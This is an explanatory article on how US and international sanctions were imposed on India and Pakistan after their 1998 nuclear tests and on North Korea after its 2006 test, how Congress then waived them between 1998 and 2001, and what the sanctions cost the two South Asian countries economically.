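# How sanctions eroded after the nuclear tests of India, Pakistan and North Korea

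## What punishment awaited a country that tested a nuclear weapon?

India announced five underground nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan announced six on 28 and 30 May, and North Korea carried out its first in October 2006. All three governments had reason to expect penalties, received them, and still have their weapons. By October 2001 the United States had waived the sanctions that its law prescribed for the Indian and Pakistani tests, according to Jeanne Grimmett's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001), a legal analysis for the US Congress. The UN sanctions on North Korea grew for more than a decade and remain in place, though enforcement has weakened.

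Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or arms sales that one state or group of states (the sender) places on another (the target). In these cases, the senders hoped the prospect of sanctions would prevent nuclear breakout, which is when a state without a working nuclear weapon acquires one. Here, breakout is considered complete once the state has tested a weapon. After that, other governments face a fait accompli that they must either reverse with great difficulty or live with.

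Other countries can discourage a government from seeking a nuclear weapon in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attempt unlikely to succeed, for example because suppliers refuse to sell an enrichment plant or inspectors keep count of the reactor fuel, so the government has less reason to start. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties afterwards. It depends mainly on whether the government believes that the countries making the threat will impose the penalties and keep them in place long enough to outweigh the value of a bomb. Governments built up both kinds of deterrence after 1968, and the punishments came mostly from Washington.

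### The line of 1 January 1967

The basic rule comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article IX, as published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested in 1964. Every other country that joins the treaty must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it accepts inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

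Changing the treaty's cutoff date would require an amendment approved by a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and even then the change would bind only the countries that ratified it. So a country that exploded its first device in 1974 or 1998 can join only as a non-nuclear state, by giving up its weapons.

India has consistently rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory, and Pakistan has traditionally said it will sign when India does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Neither had signed, so neither broke the treaty by testing. North Korea joined in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. Article X permits a party to leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme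 interests.

This difference gave other governments a stronger complaint against North Korea than against India or Pakistan. But when the US Congress wrote a penalty for nuclear tests, it borrowed the treaty's 1967 date and applied it to every country, whether or not that country had signed the treaty.

### What India's first test set in motion

India had tested once before, in May 1974, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had provided heavy water, which such reactors need to run on natural uranium. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a conversation from June 1974 in which Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". The minister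 asked him how anyone could prevent the spread of nuclear technology, and Kissinger apparently had no answer.

The treaty obliged exporters to put nuclear materials and equipment under IAEA safeguards, but it did not cover technology as such or discourage them from selling sensitive nuclear facilities in the first place. France, a major exporter, had not signed it. Kissinger chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference, and Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union met in London in 1975. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces the export-control body of that name (NSG) to that meeting. The NSG now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

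France worried that joining would make it look like part of a cartel of nuclear "haves", so Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which gave each member a veto. As a result, the guidelines went only as far as the most reluctant member would accept. Members agreed in 1975 to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two routes to bomb material, and drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under safeguards. They did not agree to demand inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear plants until the 1990s, after the Gulf War had exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme and the group had resumed the meetings it stopped in 1978.

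These measures only restricted nuclear supplies, and the guidelines do not have the force of international law. George Vest, the State Department official who helped found the group, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing weapons with its own resources. India, a large country that had already tested once, was the obvious example.

### Three American laws

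Congress wrote punishments into law with the Symington Amendment in 1976 and the Glenn Amendment in 1977 (Hathaway, *Confrontation and Retreat*). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 then tightened controls on American nuclear exports and offered incentives to join the NPT (U.S. Code, 2014). Under the 1978 act, India would have lost those exports if it had tested a second time, according to a 1983 congressional text in the CIA's files (CIA, 1983). India was then urgently seeking American components for its nuclear power station at Tarapur.

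Enrichment concentrates uranium for use in reactors or bombs. Under the Symington Amendment, as worded in the U.S. Code, a country that delivers or receives enrichment equipment, materials or technology without placing them under international safeguards loses American economic and military aid, including military training and credits. A president can continue the aid by certifying to Congress that a cut-off would seriously damage vital American interests and that he has reliable assurances that the country will not develop nuclear weapons. Congress then has 30 days to pass a resolution overturning the certificate.

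In April 1979 the Carter administration stopped aid to Pakistan after finding that the country was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became too useful to punish. In 1981 Congress wrote a special waiver for Pakistan alone, which is still in the U.S. Code. It let the president provide aid without assurances about weapons, as long as he found that the aid was in the national interest. Congress originally set the waiver to expire in 1987, extended it six times, and in 1994 removed the expiry date for past offences.

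The Pressler Amendment of 1985 grew out of unease about this arrangement, and it too applied only to Pakistan. Each year, before aid could continue, the president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The text gave him no power to waive the requirement, but the amendment was less strict than this suggests. Senator Larry Pressler, a Republican, offered the wording in 1984 with two colleagues as a substitute for a similar proposal by Senator Alan Cranston. In a memoir published by Penguin India, Pressler concedes that Cranston's version would probably have cut off the aid sooner.

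### Pakistan loses its aid in 1990

Presidents signed the certificate every year until October 1989, although American officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's weapons work. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported on a newly released State Department memo from June 1983 that described an active weapons project. The newspaper called the continued aid an apparent violation of the law. That is hard to establish, because the legal test was possession, and a country can run a weapons project for years before it possesses a device. But the certificates were plainly generous. In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wrote that Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, had "lied to us again" about limits on enrichment, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The Center concludes that until the Soviets had left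 Afghanistan, Washington never let matters reach the point where public controversy could force it to cut off aid.

The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan ended in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to sign the certification that Pakistan needed to keep receiving aid. The Los Angeles Times (1990) put the frozen military and economic aid at about half a billion dollars a year. The paper later gave a figure of $570 million, described it all as military aid, and reported that the administration still allowed private companies to sell arms to Pakistan (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that 28 F-16 fighter aircraft ordered by Pakistan were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan also owed the United States storage charges on equipment that the United States would not hand over, until Congress allowed the president to forgive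 them in 1996. By then Congress had also narrowed the ban to military aid.

Pakistan's main punishment came almost eight years before its test. It did not stop the programme, which had probably given Pakistan a weapons capability at some point in the 1980s. It also meant that American envoys had little military aid left to withdraw when they tried to talk Pakistan out of answering India's tests in May 1998. Observers widely expected the envoys to offer a settlement of the F-16 dispute as an inducement, but Pakistan still went ahead with its test.

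### The seven Glenn sanctions

In 1998 the applicable law was section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, a 1994 revision of an amendment that Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, first sponsored in 1977. Its main trigger is a nuclear detonation, which is hard to miss or dispute. If the president determines that a non-nuclear-weapon state has detonated a nuclear device, he must report this to Congress and impose the sanctions "forthwith". The law defines a device broadly, as anything designed to release more nuclear energy than the explosion of one pound of TNT. A country that receives a finished device from abroad incurs the same penalties.

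As Grimmett lists them, the sanctions in force in May 1998 obliged the US government to:

1. end foreign aid to the country, except humanitarian assistance and food;
2. stop selling it arms and defence services, and end licences for private exports of munitions;
3. end military financing, the money that Washington provides for buying American weapons;
4. refuse it any credit, guarantee or other financial help from a government agency, except humanitarian assistance;
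5. oppose loans and assistance to it from international bodies such as the World Bank;
6. forbid American banks to lend to its government, except for purchases of food and farm goods;
7. prohibit exports to it of specific goods and technology, apart from food and farm goods.

There was also an exception for certain intelligence transactions. The fifth item has the widest reach, since a poor country may depend on World Bank money far more than on American aid. It is also the least certain to have an effect, because the United States can vote against a loan without being able to block it.

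The president could do little to avoid imposing the sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices* let him delay them once, for up to 30 days of continuous congressional session, if he certified that imposing them immediately would harm national security. The delay allowed the Senate to use a fast-track procedure for a resolution that would let him waive the sanctions. He could not waive them unless Congress passed such a resolution. Other American laws also penalised a nuclear test, but the Congressional Research Service found them mostly redundant, and each either allowed a waiver, was not mandatory at the outset or merely gave guidance.

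Grimmett also found no clause in Section 102(b) for suspending or ending the sanctions, and concluded that Congress would apparently have to pass a new law to do so. By contrast, penalties under a neighbouring section of the 1994 act, on people who finance proliferation, end after at least 12 months if the president makes certain findings. Grimmett also points out that the offence under Section 102(b) is having detonated a device while a non-nuclear-weapon state, which nothing the country does later can change. The sanctions would therefore still apply if it stopped testing, signed treaties or dismantled its bombs.

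In the Senate in July 1998, Glenn described his record as one of "both carrots and the sticks" (Congressional Record, 1998). Section 102(b) alone contained only penalties. That makes sense if the only aim is to deter a government from testing, but it is a poor tool for bargaining with one that has already tested, because the president can offer nothing in return for restraint until Congress gives him something to offer.

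### Who can call it off

Congress could lift US sanctions whenever it liked. Any parliament or cabinet that imposes a national sanction can likewise lift it without asking other countries. The farmers, bankers and exporters who lose business are voters or donors at home, and they know which officials to lobby. In 1998 the sanctions on India and Pakistan came from individual governments, so each could drop its own.

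The UN Security Council can impose mandatory sanctions, which bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members, who are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT. Unless the resolution has an expiry date, ending the sanctions takes another resolution passed the same way, so any one permanent member can keep them in place. After North Korea's first test, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions with no expiry date in resolution 1718 of October 2006. Such sanctions are very hard to repeal but easier to neglect, because the UN has no customs officers of its own and relies on each member to police its own ports, banks and companies. A permanent member that cannot get the sanctions lifted can still let its traders ignore them.

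If a country tests despite the threat of sanctions, the threat has failed at its main purpose, however it was drafted, and the sender must either impose sanctions that also hurt itself or let the matter drop. Sanctions lose customers for the sender's farmers and borrowers for its banks, and they weaken its influence over a newly nuclear country when it most wants that influence. The sender may still accept these losses to warn the next country or to slow the growth of the new arsenal, but these aims compete with everything else it wants from the target, and the test has already happened.

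The Glenn Amendment was one answer to this, because a threat of punishment is more believable when the president has no choice about carrying it out. But the law bound only the president, so Congress could still change its mind. Within 18 months of the 1998 tests, Congress went from applauding strict sanctions to urging the president to waive the Glenn, Pressler and Symington penalties, as Hathaway recounts in *Confrontation and Retreat*, from the Arms Control Association.

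## How were the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan imposed and then undone?

President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on India on 13 May 1998, two days after its first test that year and the same day as its last. He imposed them on Pakistan on 30 May, two days after it started testing. Each time he signed a presidential determination, a short order stating that a non-nuclear-weapon state had detonated a nuclear device and directing federal agencies to apply the seven sanctions of the Glenn Amendment. No president had used the law before. Congress passed the first exemption 64 days after the first Indian test, and by the end of October 1999 it had given the president power to waive all seven sanctions.

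### The delay that Clinton did not use

After India's tests on 11 May, Clinton's officials told the Indian government that it could avoid sanctions by renouncing further tests and the deployment of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service presumes that Clinton had in mind the 30-day delay that the law allowed. India tested twice more on 13 May, and Clinton signed the sanctions order that day. He did not use the delay for Pakistan either.

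Grimmett concludes that by imposing the sanctions at once, Clinton appeared to give up the fast-track route to a waiver along with the delay. To use that waiver, he would have had to certify that the sanctions would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger national security. The State Department told senators that it would need new legislation to end the sanctions, so any relief had to come through ordinary bills. Members of Congress could write these around their own priorities, and they started with wheat.

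### Turning a vague law into rules

The Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, stopped new business in India on 13 May, and the State Department revoked arms export licences for India a week later. But the administration did not announce a full plan until 18 June, 38 days after the first test. The law left several important terms undefined, which caused problems for officials but also gave them some discretion.

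The law exempted "humanitarian assistance" without explaining what that covered. The US Agency for International Development decided that the term included polio prevention, family planning and some women's programmes. Together with exemptions in other laws, this interpretation protected $36.3 million of the $54.3 million in development aid that India was due to receive that year. The law also had no clause on existing contracts, and the lending agencies went ahead with deals they had already committed to.

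Washington needed other governments' votes to stop loans to the two countries from bodies such as the World Bank. On 12 June the G8 countries agreed to oppose all such loans except those for basic human needs, which the US Treasury took to include education, maternal health, water, cheap housing and rural development. By November the Congressional Research Service judged from votes at the World Bank that most loan requests would qualify. The administration had already agreed in July, as Pakistan warned that it might default on its debts, to let the International Monetary Fund (IMF) negotiate a rescue. The United States would withhold its support only in the final vote, and a Treasury official pointed out that it had no veto there, so other members could approve the loan.

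The United States government never issued rules for the ban on bank loans to the two governments. Murphy (1998), in *Bank Loan Denial for Nuclear Proliferation under Section 102(b)*, notes that the law left open what counted as the government, a United States bank or a loan, and which agency would enforce the ban. These gaps mattered a great deal in India, where an American bank with a branch had to keep cash at the state-controlled central bank and hold reserves in Indian treasury bills or the bonds of state-owned companies, so it lent to the state just by staying open. If the Treasury had copied the definition of "government" from its 1991 sanctions on Iraq, the American branches in India would have had to close.

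The banks asked the Treasury to be cautious. The State Department repeatedly promised an executive order on bank loans, but none came, and for almost six months the banks decided for themselves what the law required. Stuart Eizenstat, an under secretary of state, told a House committee in June that the law was "in some respects a very vague act".

Vague wording sometimes led to strict measures as well as lenient ones. The law restricted exports of "specific goods and technology" without naming any, and some industry groups argued that the Commerce Department could restrict only nuclear-related goods. The department went further, and on 22 June it banned exports of goods it controlled for nuclear or missile reasons to any buyer in either country. It also restricted sales of powerful computers and other sensitive items to military bodies, and promised to look favourably on most of the rest.

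### Wheat

The ban on government credit had no exemption for food, unlike the sanctions on aid, bank loans and technology exports. The Justice Department reportedly concluded that the Agriculture Department could no longer guarantee loans for grain sales to either country. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, a crop of the Pacific Northwest. In 1997 it had bought 81 million bushels of American wheat of all kinds, almost all of it with such guarantees. It was about to buy more through a tender for 365,000 tonnes that closed on 15 July.

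On 9 July Senator Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the Agriculture Export Relief Act, and the Senate passed it 98 to 0 the same day, without the usual committee review. *To amend the Arms Export Control Act, and for other purposes* (U.S. Senate, 1998), the printed bill, lists 21 co-sponsors. The index of the Congressional Record (1998) lists letters about the bill from the National Association of Wheat Growers, the association of state agriculture departments and the White House.

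McConnell told the Senate that "there is no leverage in curtailing or cutting off our sales", only lost income for farmers (Roll Call, *Agriculture Export Relief Act of 1998*, 1998). President Clinton welcomed the Senate's vote, rejected using food as a weapon, and asked Congress for "the broadest possible flexibility" in applying the law (*Statement on Senate Action on Legislation on Sanctions Against India and Pakistan*, 1998).

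The original Senate bill would have given the president some flexibility by letting him waive other sanctions too, but its supporters dropped that provision after Senator Glenn threatened a filibuster. In the House, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, Robert Livingston and David Obey, urged a more considered approach without success. Hathaway found almost no mention of non-proliferation in the House debate, and the members who cared most about the subject stayed away.

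The House passed the bill by voice vote on 14 July, and the Senate accepted it the same day (Rediff, *US senate exempts agriculture credits from sanctions*, 1998). Clinton signed it at once. American farmers won the Pakistani contract the next day, and a week later Clinton put the sale at 300,000 tons (White House, 1998).

The act amended the Glenn Amendment. It freed Agriculture Department credits from the sanctions until 30 September 1999 and permanently exempted government finance for medicine and medical supplies. It also let American banks lend the two governments money to buy fertiliser as well as food. The rest of the seven sanctions stayed as they were.

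### The first Brownback amendment

Glenn's threat delayed the wider waiver by only six days. On 15 July the Senate adopted a similar provision by voice vote, as an amendment to a farm spending bill. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican who chaired the subcommittee on South Asia, sponsored the amendment. Glenn was away, training for a space shuttle flight. An insider told Hathaway that nobody had deliberately planned it that way, but that the timing was more than a happy coincidence. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the Senate had held no hearings, but he did not block the amendment.

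The House never voted on the provision separately. The administration had concentrated on the Senate, where Pakistan had more support, and left a committee of both houses to settle the final text. The House approved the whole farm bill on 2 October by 333 votes to 53, as Voteview's *105th Congress > House > Vote 1099* (1998) records. Congress then folded the bill into a much larger spending package, and the India-Pakistan Relief Act became law on 21 October, 163 days after the first test.

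The act let the president waive four of the seven sanctions for up to a year: those on aid, government credit, international loans and bank loans. He could also waive the older Pressler and Symington penalties on Pakistan, but not the bans on arms sales, military financing and sensitive technology. He had to consult four committees first, but the act did not make a waiver depend on anything India or Pakistan did. In July the administration, through Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia, had asked for power to waive all the sanctions, to be used only when the two countries made "substantial progress" on non-proliferation and other security goals.

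Clinton announced his first waivers on 7 November, 180 days after the first test, and signed the formal order on 1 December. He cited the two countries' commitments on further testing. For both countries, he restored military training and the programmes of the Export-Import Bank and two other agencies that support American business abroad, and he lifted the ban on bank loans. He dropped American opposition to international loans only for the rescue package that Pakistan was negotiating with the IMF.

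### Why Congress changed its mind

The day after India's first tests, Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa called them an infamy, echoing Franklin Roosevelt's Pearl Harbor speech. Eight weeks later, no senator voted against the first exemption. The cost to farmers explains much of this, but members were having doubts before the wheat tender became urgent. On 4 June, Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana wrote to colleagues that the threat of sanctions had failed to stop either country from testing. He also feared that the penalties would destabilise a nuclear-armed Pakistan. The index of the Congressional Record lists a bill of 19 June, the day after the administration announced its plan, that would have left nuclear proliferation sanctions to the president's discretion.

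Hathaway emphasizes the growing influence of Indian-Americans, whose population grew from 387,000 in 1980 to 1.2 million in 1997. They were on average well educated and well paid, and they gave money to both parties. Eight members of the House founded its India caucus after the 1992 elections, and by mid-1999 it had 115 members. Business groups such as the U.S.-India Business Council also lobbied for sanctions relief, and some members of Congress had come to see India as a counterweight to China.

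These influences explain the later steps better than the first one, the July exemption. Many leaders of the India caucus kept quiet after the tests, and some privately suggested that the caucus condemn India. The exemption mainly helped sales to Pakistan, which had no caucus and a far smaller community in the United States. It passed because wheat growers faced a loss by a specific date.

Supporters of the exemption also argued that narrower sanctions would last longer because they would be easier to defend at home. Hathaway dismisses this as a rationalisation, and he is probably right about most members' motives. But the prediction was not entirely wrong, since the bans on arms sales, military financing and sensitive technology, which hurt fewer American voters, remained for more than three years.

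Those who wanted to keep the sanctions had two replies. One was that full and painful penalties would be a lesson to other governments considering a bomb. McConnell's point that lost wheat sales would not reverse Pakistan's decision does not rebut this, because the lesson was meant for countries that had not yet decided. But the United States could not teach the lesson alone. Japan and several European countries had suspended some aid, though the Congressional Research Service questioned how long the suspensions would last.

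The other reply was that Congress weakened the president's bargaining position by passing relief without conditions. Inderfurth's request rested on the idea that the president could offer to lift sanctions in return for specific steps. The Congressional Research Service thought that India and Pakistan had probably concluded that Congress cared more about American exports than about strengthening the president's hand. Both declined to trade concessions directly for relief. It is hard to know whether a firmer Congress would have got more from them, since neither had shown any sign of giving up its weapons, but it is unlikely to have got less.

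Congress still supported sanctions in general. In the same month that Clinton imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan, the House passed a religious freedom bill that by some estimates could have led to sanctions on as many as 75 countries. Hathaway argues that sanctions laws appeal to Congress because they give it a say in foreign policy and a way to warn other governments, with few drawbacks at the time of passage. Few people in 1985 expected the Pressler Amendment ever to take effect. The Glenn Amendment also did no harm until a country tested. It then took effect automatically, so members faced losses to their own farmers and banks before they had debated whether to accept them.

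### An open-ended waiver

The 1998 relief was temporary. The farm exemption expired on 30 September 1999 and Clinton's waivers on 21 October. In June 1999 Eizenstat told the House Agriculture Committee that the administration wanted permanent authority to waive all the Glenn sanctions on the two countries. Brownback proposed a second amendment, this time to the defence spending bill, and business groups again supported it.

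A committee of both houses agreed the final text of the bill on 11 October 1999. The next day Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government. The House passed the bill on 13 October and the Senate on 14 October, and only one member of either chamber spoke on the floor to question giving up the sanctions on Pakistan at that moment. Two events that summer had also failed to slow the amendment: Pakistan took part in an incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil, in Kashmir, and India published a draft doctrine for nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

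Clinton signed the waiver law on 25 October 1999, 532 days after the first test. It let him waive all seven sanctions, along with the Pressler and Symington penalties, with no time limit. For arms sales, military financing and technology exports, he had to certify that the restriction was not in the national security interest. A waiver would lapse if the country tested again. An earlier draft would have suspended the sanctions for five years. The State Department preferred the final version because the president could still withhold relief during negotiations.

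On 27 October 1999 Clinton waived the sanctions for specific programmes in each country. For India, the waiver covered the Export-Import Bank, investment insurance, trade promotion, military training, farm credits, bank loans to the government, and grants to conserve elephants, rhinos and tigers. For Pakistan, it covered only farm credits and bank loans. Pakistan's coup that month had triggered a separate law that cut off aid to any country whose army deposes an elected leader, so the nuclear waiver could not have restored most aid to Pakistan.

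### The Entity List

The Commerce Department handled the ban on technology exports separately, through its own regulations. On 19 November 1998, 12 days after Clinton began easing the other sanctions, the department formally added Indian and Pakistani organisations to its Entity List, the register of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. It named more than 200 in India and nearly 100 in Pakistan, including subsidiaries. Some were military, and the department had linked others to nuclear or missile work. Exporters needed a licence to send the nuclear and missile organisations almost anything the department regulated, and could expect a refusal.

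Exporters objected to the length of the list, and Congress sided with them in the second Brownback amendment. It included a non-binding statement that such broad controls were inconsistent with American security interests, and that the government should restrict only organisations making "direct and material contributions" to missile programmes and weapons of mass destruction. In March 2000, 22 months after the tests, the Commerce Department cited this statement when it removed 51 Indian bodies from the list. For the bodies that remained, it replaced the presumption of refusal with a presumption of approval for goods not on its list of controlled items. Neither change required Clinton to sign a waiver.

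### What was left in the summer of 2001

By August 2001 the sanctions that remained were mostly military, though the restrictions on Pakistan were broader.

| Sanction | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | In force, except for exempt aid and the programmes waived in 1999 | In force, with separate bans because of the coup and unpaid debts |
| Arms sales and munitions licences | In force | In force, with one exception from 9 August |
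| Military financing | In force | In force |
| Government credit | Waived for the main lending agencies and for farm goods | Waived for farm goods only |
| Opposition to international loans | In force, except for basic human needs | In force, except for basic human needs |
| Bank loans to the government | Waived | Waived |
| Technology exports | In force, with a shorter Entity List | In force, with easier licences for ordinary goods |

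The exception for Pakistan allowed the sale of ammunition and of spare parts for helicopters and armoured vehicles, which its troops needed for UN peacekeeping in Sierra Leone. By then President George W. Bush had been hinting for months that he wanted to end the sanctions on India and, less eagerly, those on Pakistan, according to Rennack's *India and Pakistan* (2002). On 24 August Joseph Biden, who now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged Bush to lift the economic sanctions on India. Biden saw a case for lifting those on Pakistan too, but only after the United States had dealt with Chinese missile technology going there. On 5 September, 50 members of the House asked Bush to consider substantial changes to the Entity List. Bush waived all the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries on 22 September, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

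## What did the 1998 sanctions cost India and Pakistan, and what did they win?

India lost some foreign investment in 1998 and made up for it within months by borrowing from Indians abroad. Pakistan, which depended on a loan from the IMF, came close to a general default on its foreign debts. Both governments promised not to test again and have kept that promise, but they refused every demand that would have limited their arsenals.

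The full package of American sanctions was in force for only about two months, so economists had little to measure. Two studies published in autumn 1999 gave widely different estimates of its effect.

### What the American measures cost

In March 1999 the House Committee on Ways and Means, which handles trade, asked the U.S. International Trade Commission what the sanctions had cost and what would happen if Clinton's waivers ran out. The commission's staff telephoned companies and ran a computer model of world trade, and the commission published its findings that September as *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999).

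The staff contacted 269 firms and trade associations, mainly in industries whose exports to India or Pakistan had dropped sharply. That made the survey more likely to reach companies with a grievance, but most did not report one. Of the 269, 166 did not reply and 35 declined to take part. Among the 68 that answered, 43 said that the sanctions had hurt them or would hurt them if reimposed, and 25 reported no effect. Makers of industrial machinery estimated their lost exports at $13 million to $15 million, and electronics firms estimated theirs at about $10 million. Banks complained mostly about not knowing what the rules would be. Many firms also feared that customers would now see Americans as unreliable suppliers, a loss that nobody could estimate.

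The staff estimated what share of American exports in each industry the sanctions would block, then modeled how production and prices in 45 countries and regions would adjust to the loss of those exports. They expressed the harm to each country as the sum of money whose loss would leave it equally badly off. This was $320 million for India and $57 million for Pakistan, each about 0.1 percent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). For the United States it was $161 million, or 0.002 percent of GDP.

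The figure for Pakistan is the least certain. The model had no separate data for the country, so the staff assigned it 64 percent of the loss for a region made up of India's smaller neighbours. They attributed about $20 million of Pakistan's cost to the loss of American farm credits. In the model, withholding those credits saved the United States $27 million, because cheap credit subsidises foreign buyers. By this estimate, the sanction that Congress rushed to lift benefited the United States as a whole but hurt its wheat growers.

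The model covered only trade restrictions and farm credits. It left out the loss of Export-Import Bank finance and investment insurance, the ban on bank loans, and American opposition to IMF lending. However, the staff thought the trade cuts they simulated were probably larger than the real ones.

The U.S. International Trade Commission also reported other estimates, made using different methods. The Institute for International Economics, a Washington research body, added up the American aid and credit that India lost in 1998 and got $554 million. Its figure for Pakistan was $405 million a year, about 1 percent of national income, but that was an average for 1991 to 1998, so it mostly reflected the earlier Pressler cut-off. The Indian government reportedly put India's cost at about $1.5 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

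Trade figures show a similar pattern for India. American exports to India fell by 2.6 percent in 1998, but in the first quarter of 1999 they were 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Exports to Pakistan fell by 41 percent in 1998, mostly for reasons other than sanctions. Pakistan was already cutting its imports from all countries under an IMF programme, and American wheat shipments had stopped in March, two months before the tests.

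The controls on sensitive technology covered little trade at first. In the year before the tests, the United States licensed less than $10 million of the newly banned goods for export to India, according to the Commerce Department. The department expected the ban to reduce sales to Pakistan by about $1.3 million a year, but it could not predict the effect of the Entity List. No other country introduced new controls of this kind, and foreign suppliers could provide many of the goods that only the United States restricted.

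### What allies withheld

In *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, Morrow and Carriere (1999) tracked the loans and investment entering and leaving each country, since any effect on output would take years to appear. These included government aid, lending by international bodies, and private money.

Fourteen countries suspended aid, but only Japan's cuts were large. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans and $30 million in grants to India. It also suspended all its loans to Pakistan, worth $231 million in 1997–98, and cancelled about $55 million in grants. Germany put $168 million of new aid to India on hold, Sweden cancelled $119 million, and Denmark, Canada and Australia withheld still smaller amounts.

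International lenders could do more damage, but the United States held less than 18 percent of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. The G7 together held about 45 percent, so it needed others, such as the Nordic countries, for a majority. The boards rarely vote, and managers do not bring them a loan if they find that shareholders with a majority of votes oppose it. American officials therefore asked for loans to be held back before they reached the boards.

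The World Bank postponed loans to India, including $450 million for a national power grid and $275 million for highways in Haryana state. In all, India had to wait for about $1.2 billion in new international loans. But the exception for basic human needs was generous. In June 1998 the United States did not oppose a $543 million package for health, education, nutrition and rural development in Andhra Pradesh state.

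Yet India received $2.7 billion in foreign aid between April 1998 and March 1999, only 5 percent less than the year before. A development bank commits money when it signs a loan and pays it out as the project is built, usually over four to eight years at the World Bank. The sanctions stopped new commitments but not payouts from existing loans, so India would have felt the loss only years later, and only if the freeze had lasted.

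### The private money that left India

Private investors pulled back much faster. India's net capital inflow in April–June 1998 was about $4.2 billion lower than in the same quarter of 1997, a fall equal to about 1 percent of GDP. Foreigners invested less in Indian companies and shares, and Indian firms borrowed less abroad.

The sanctions were only one possible cause. The Asian financial crisis, which began in Thailand in July 1997, had made investors wary of poorer countries, and some feared a war between India and Pakistan. In June India's new government also proposed higher import tariffs and a loose budget. Morrow and Carriere used share prices to try to separate these influences. The Indian market fell by about 27 percent between the tests and the end of 1998, compared with 4 percent in the rest of Asia. They blamed most of the fall on economic policy, because shares did not recover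 after the United States eased the sanctions.

News about sanctions moved Indian share prices on particular days. Just after Washington announced its full sanctions plan on 18 June, Indian shares fell almost 10 percent relative to the rest of Asia. When the Senate voted on 9 July to exempt farm credits from sanctions, Indian shares rose about 12 percent relative to other markets. India hardly used those credits and had drawn none of its $20 million allowance that year, so traders presumably saw the vote as a sign that Congress would lift other sanctions too.

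Foreign investors in London normally paid about 10 percent more for certificates representing Indian shares than the shares cost in India, because the certificates saved them tax and trading costs. This premium disappeared within two weeks of the tests, and in mid-June the certificates sold at a discount of about 10 percent. The premium was above 5 percent again after Clinton eased the sanctions.

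India had two ways to cover the shortfall. It entered the crisis with $26 billion in foreign currency reserves, enough to pay for about six months of imports. In August, the state-owned State Bank of India also sold five-year Resurgent India Bonds to Indians living abroad and to companies they owned. The sale raised $4.2 billion, about as much as inflows had fallen in April–June, and by October the reserves were larger than before the tests. India had to repay the bonds with interest, and the credit-rating agency Duff & Phelps warned that costlier borrowing could add to the country's debts. But the bonds gave the government a source of dollars that did not depend on foreign governments or foreign fund managers.

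### Pakistan's brush with default

Pakistan had no such cushion. In October 1997 the IMF had agreed to lend it $1.56 billion in instalments in return for economic reforms, and the World Bank had added another loan. In April 1998 the IMF still had $1.2 billion left to pay out. Pakistan's reserves stood at $1.4 billion, and it needed about $2 billion in net inflows that year to avoid running them down or cutting imports. Unlike the World Bank's loans for building projects in India, these loans were paid out within a year or two, so withholding them hurt immediately.

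On 28 May, the day of its first tests, the Pakistani government froze all foreign currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks. The freeze stopped remittances from Pakistanis abroad, a major source of foreign currency. The United States and its partners then held up the IMF and World Bank loans, and new private investment almost stopped. On 10 July, a Pakistani newspaper quoted an IMF director as saying that the G8 countries would make the final decision on the loan, and the Karachi stock market fell to a record low. The Islamic Development Bank had arranged a $1.5 billion rescue from Arab banks, on condition that Pakistan repair its relations with Washington and the IMF. By 10 September it could offer only $200 million of its own.

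In Pakistan, the open-market price of a dollar rose from 45 rupees in early May 1998 to 63 in mid-July. By early November the country's foreign exchange reserves had shrunk to $458 million, about three weeks' worth of imports. Pakistan had stopped paying some of its foreign debts, and its arrears passed $1.5 billion. The IMF finally released $575 million in January 1999, with the United States abstaining.

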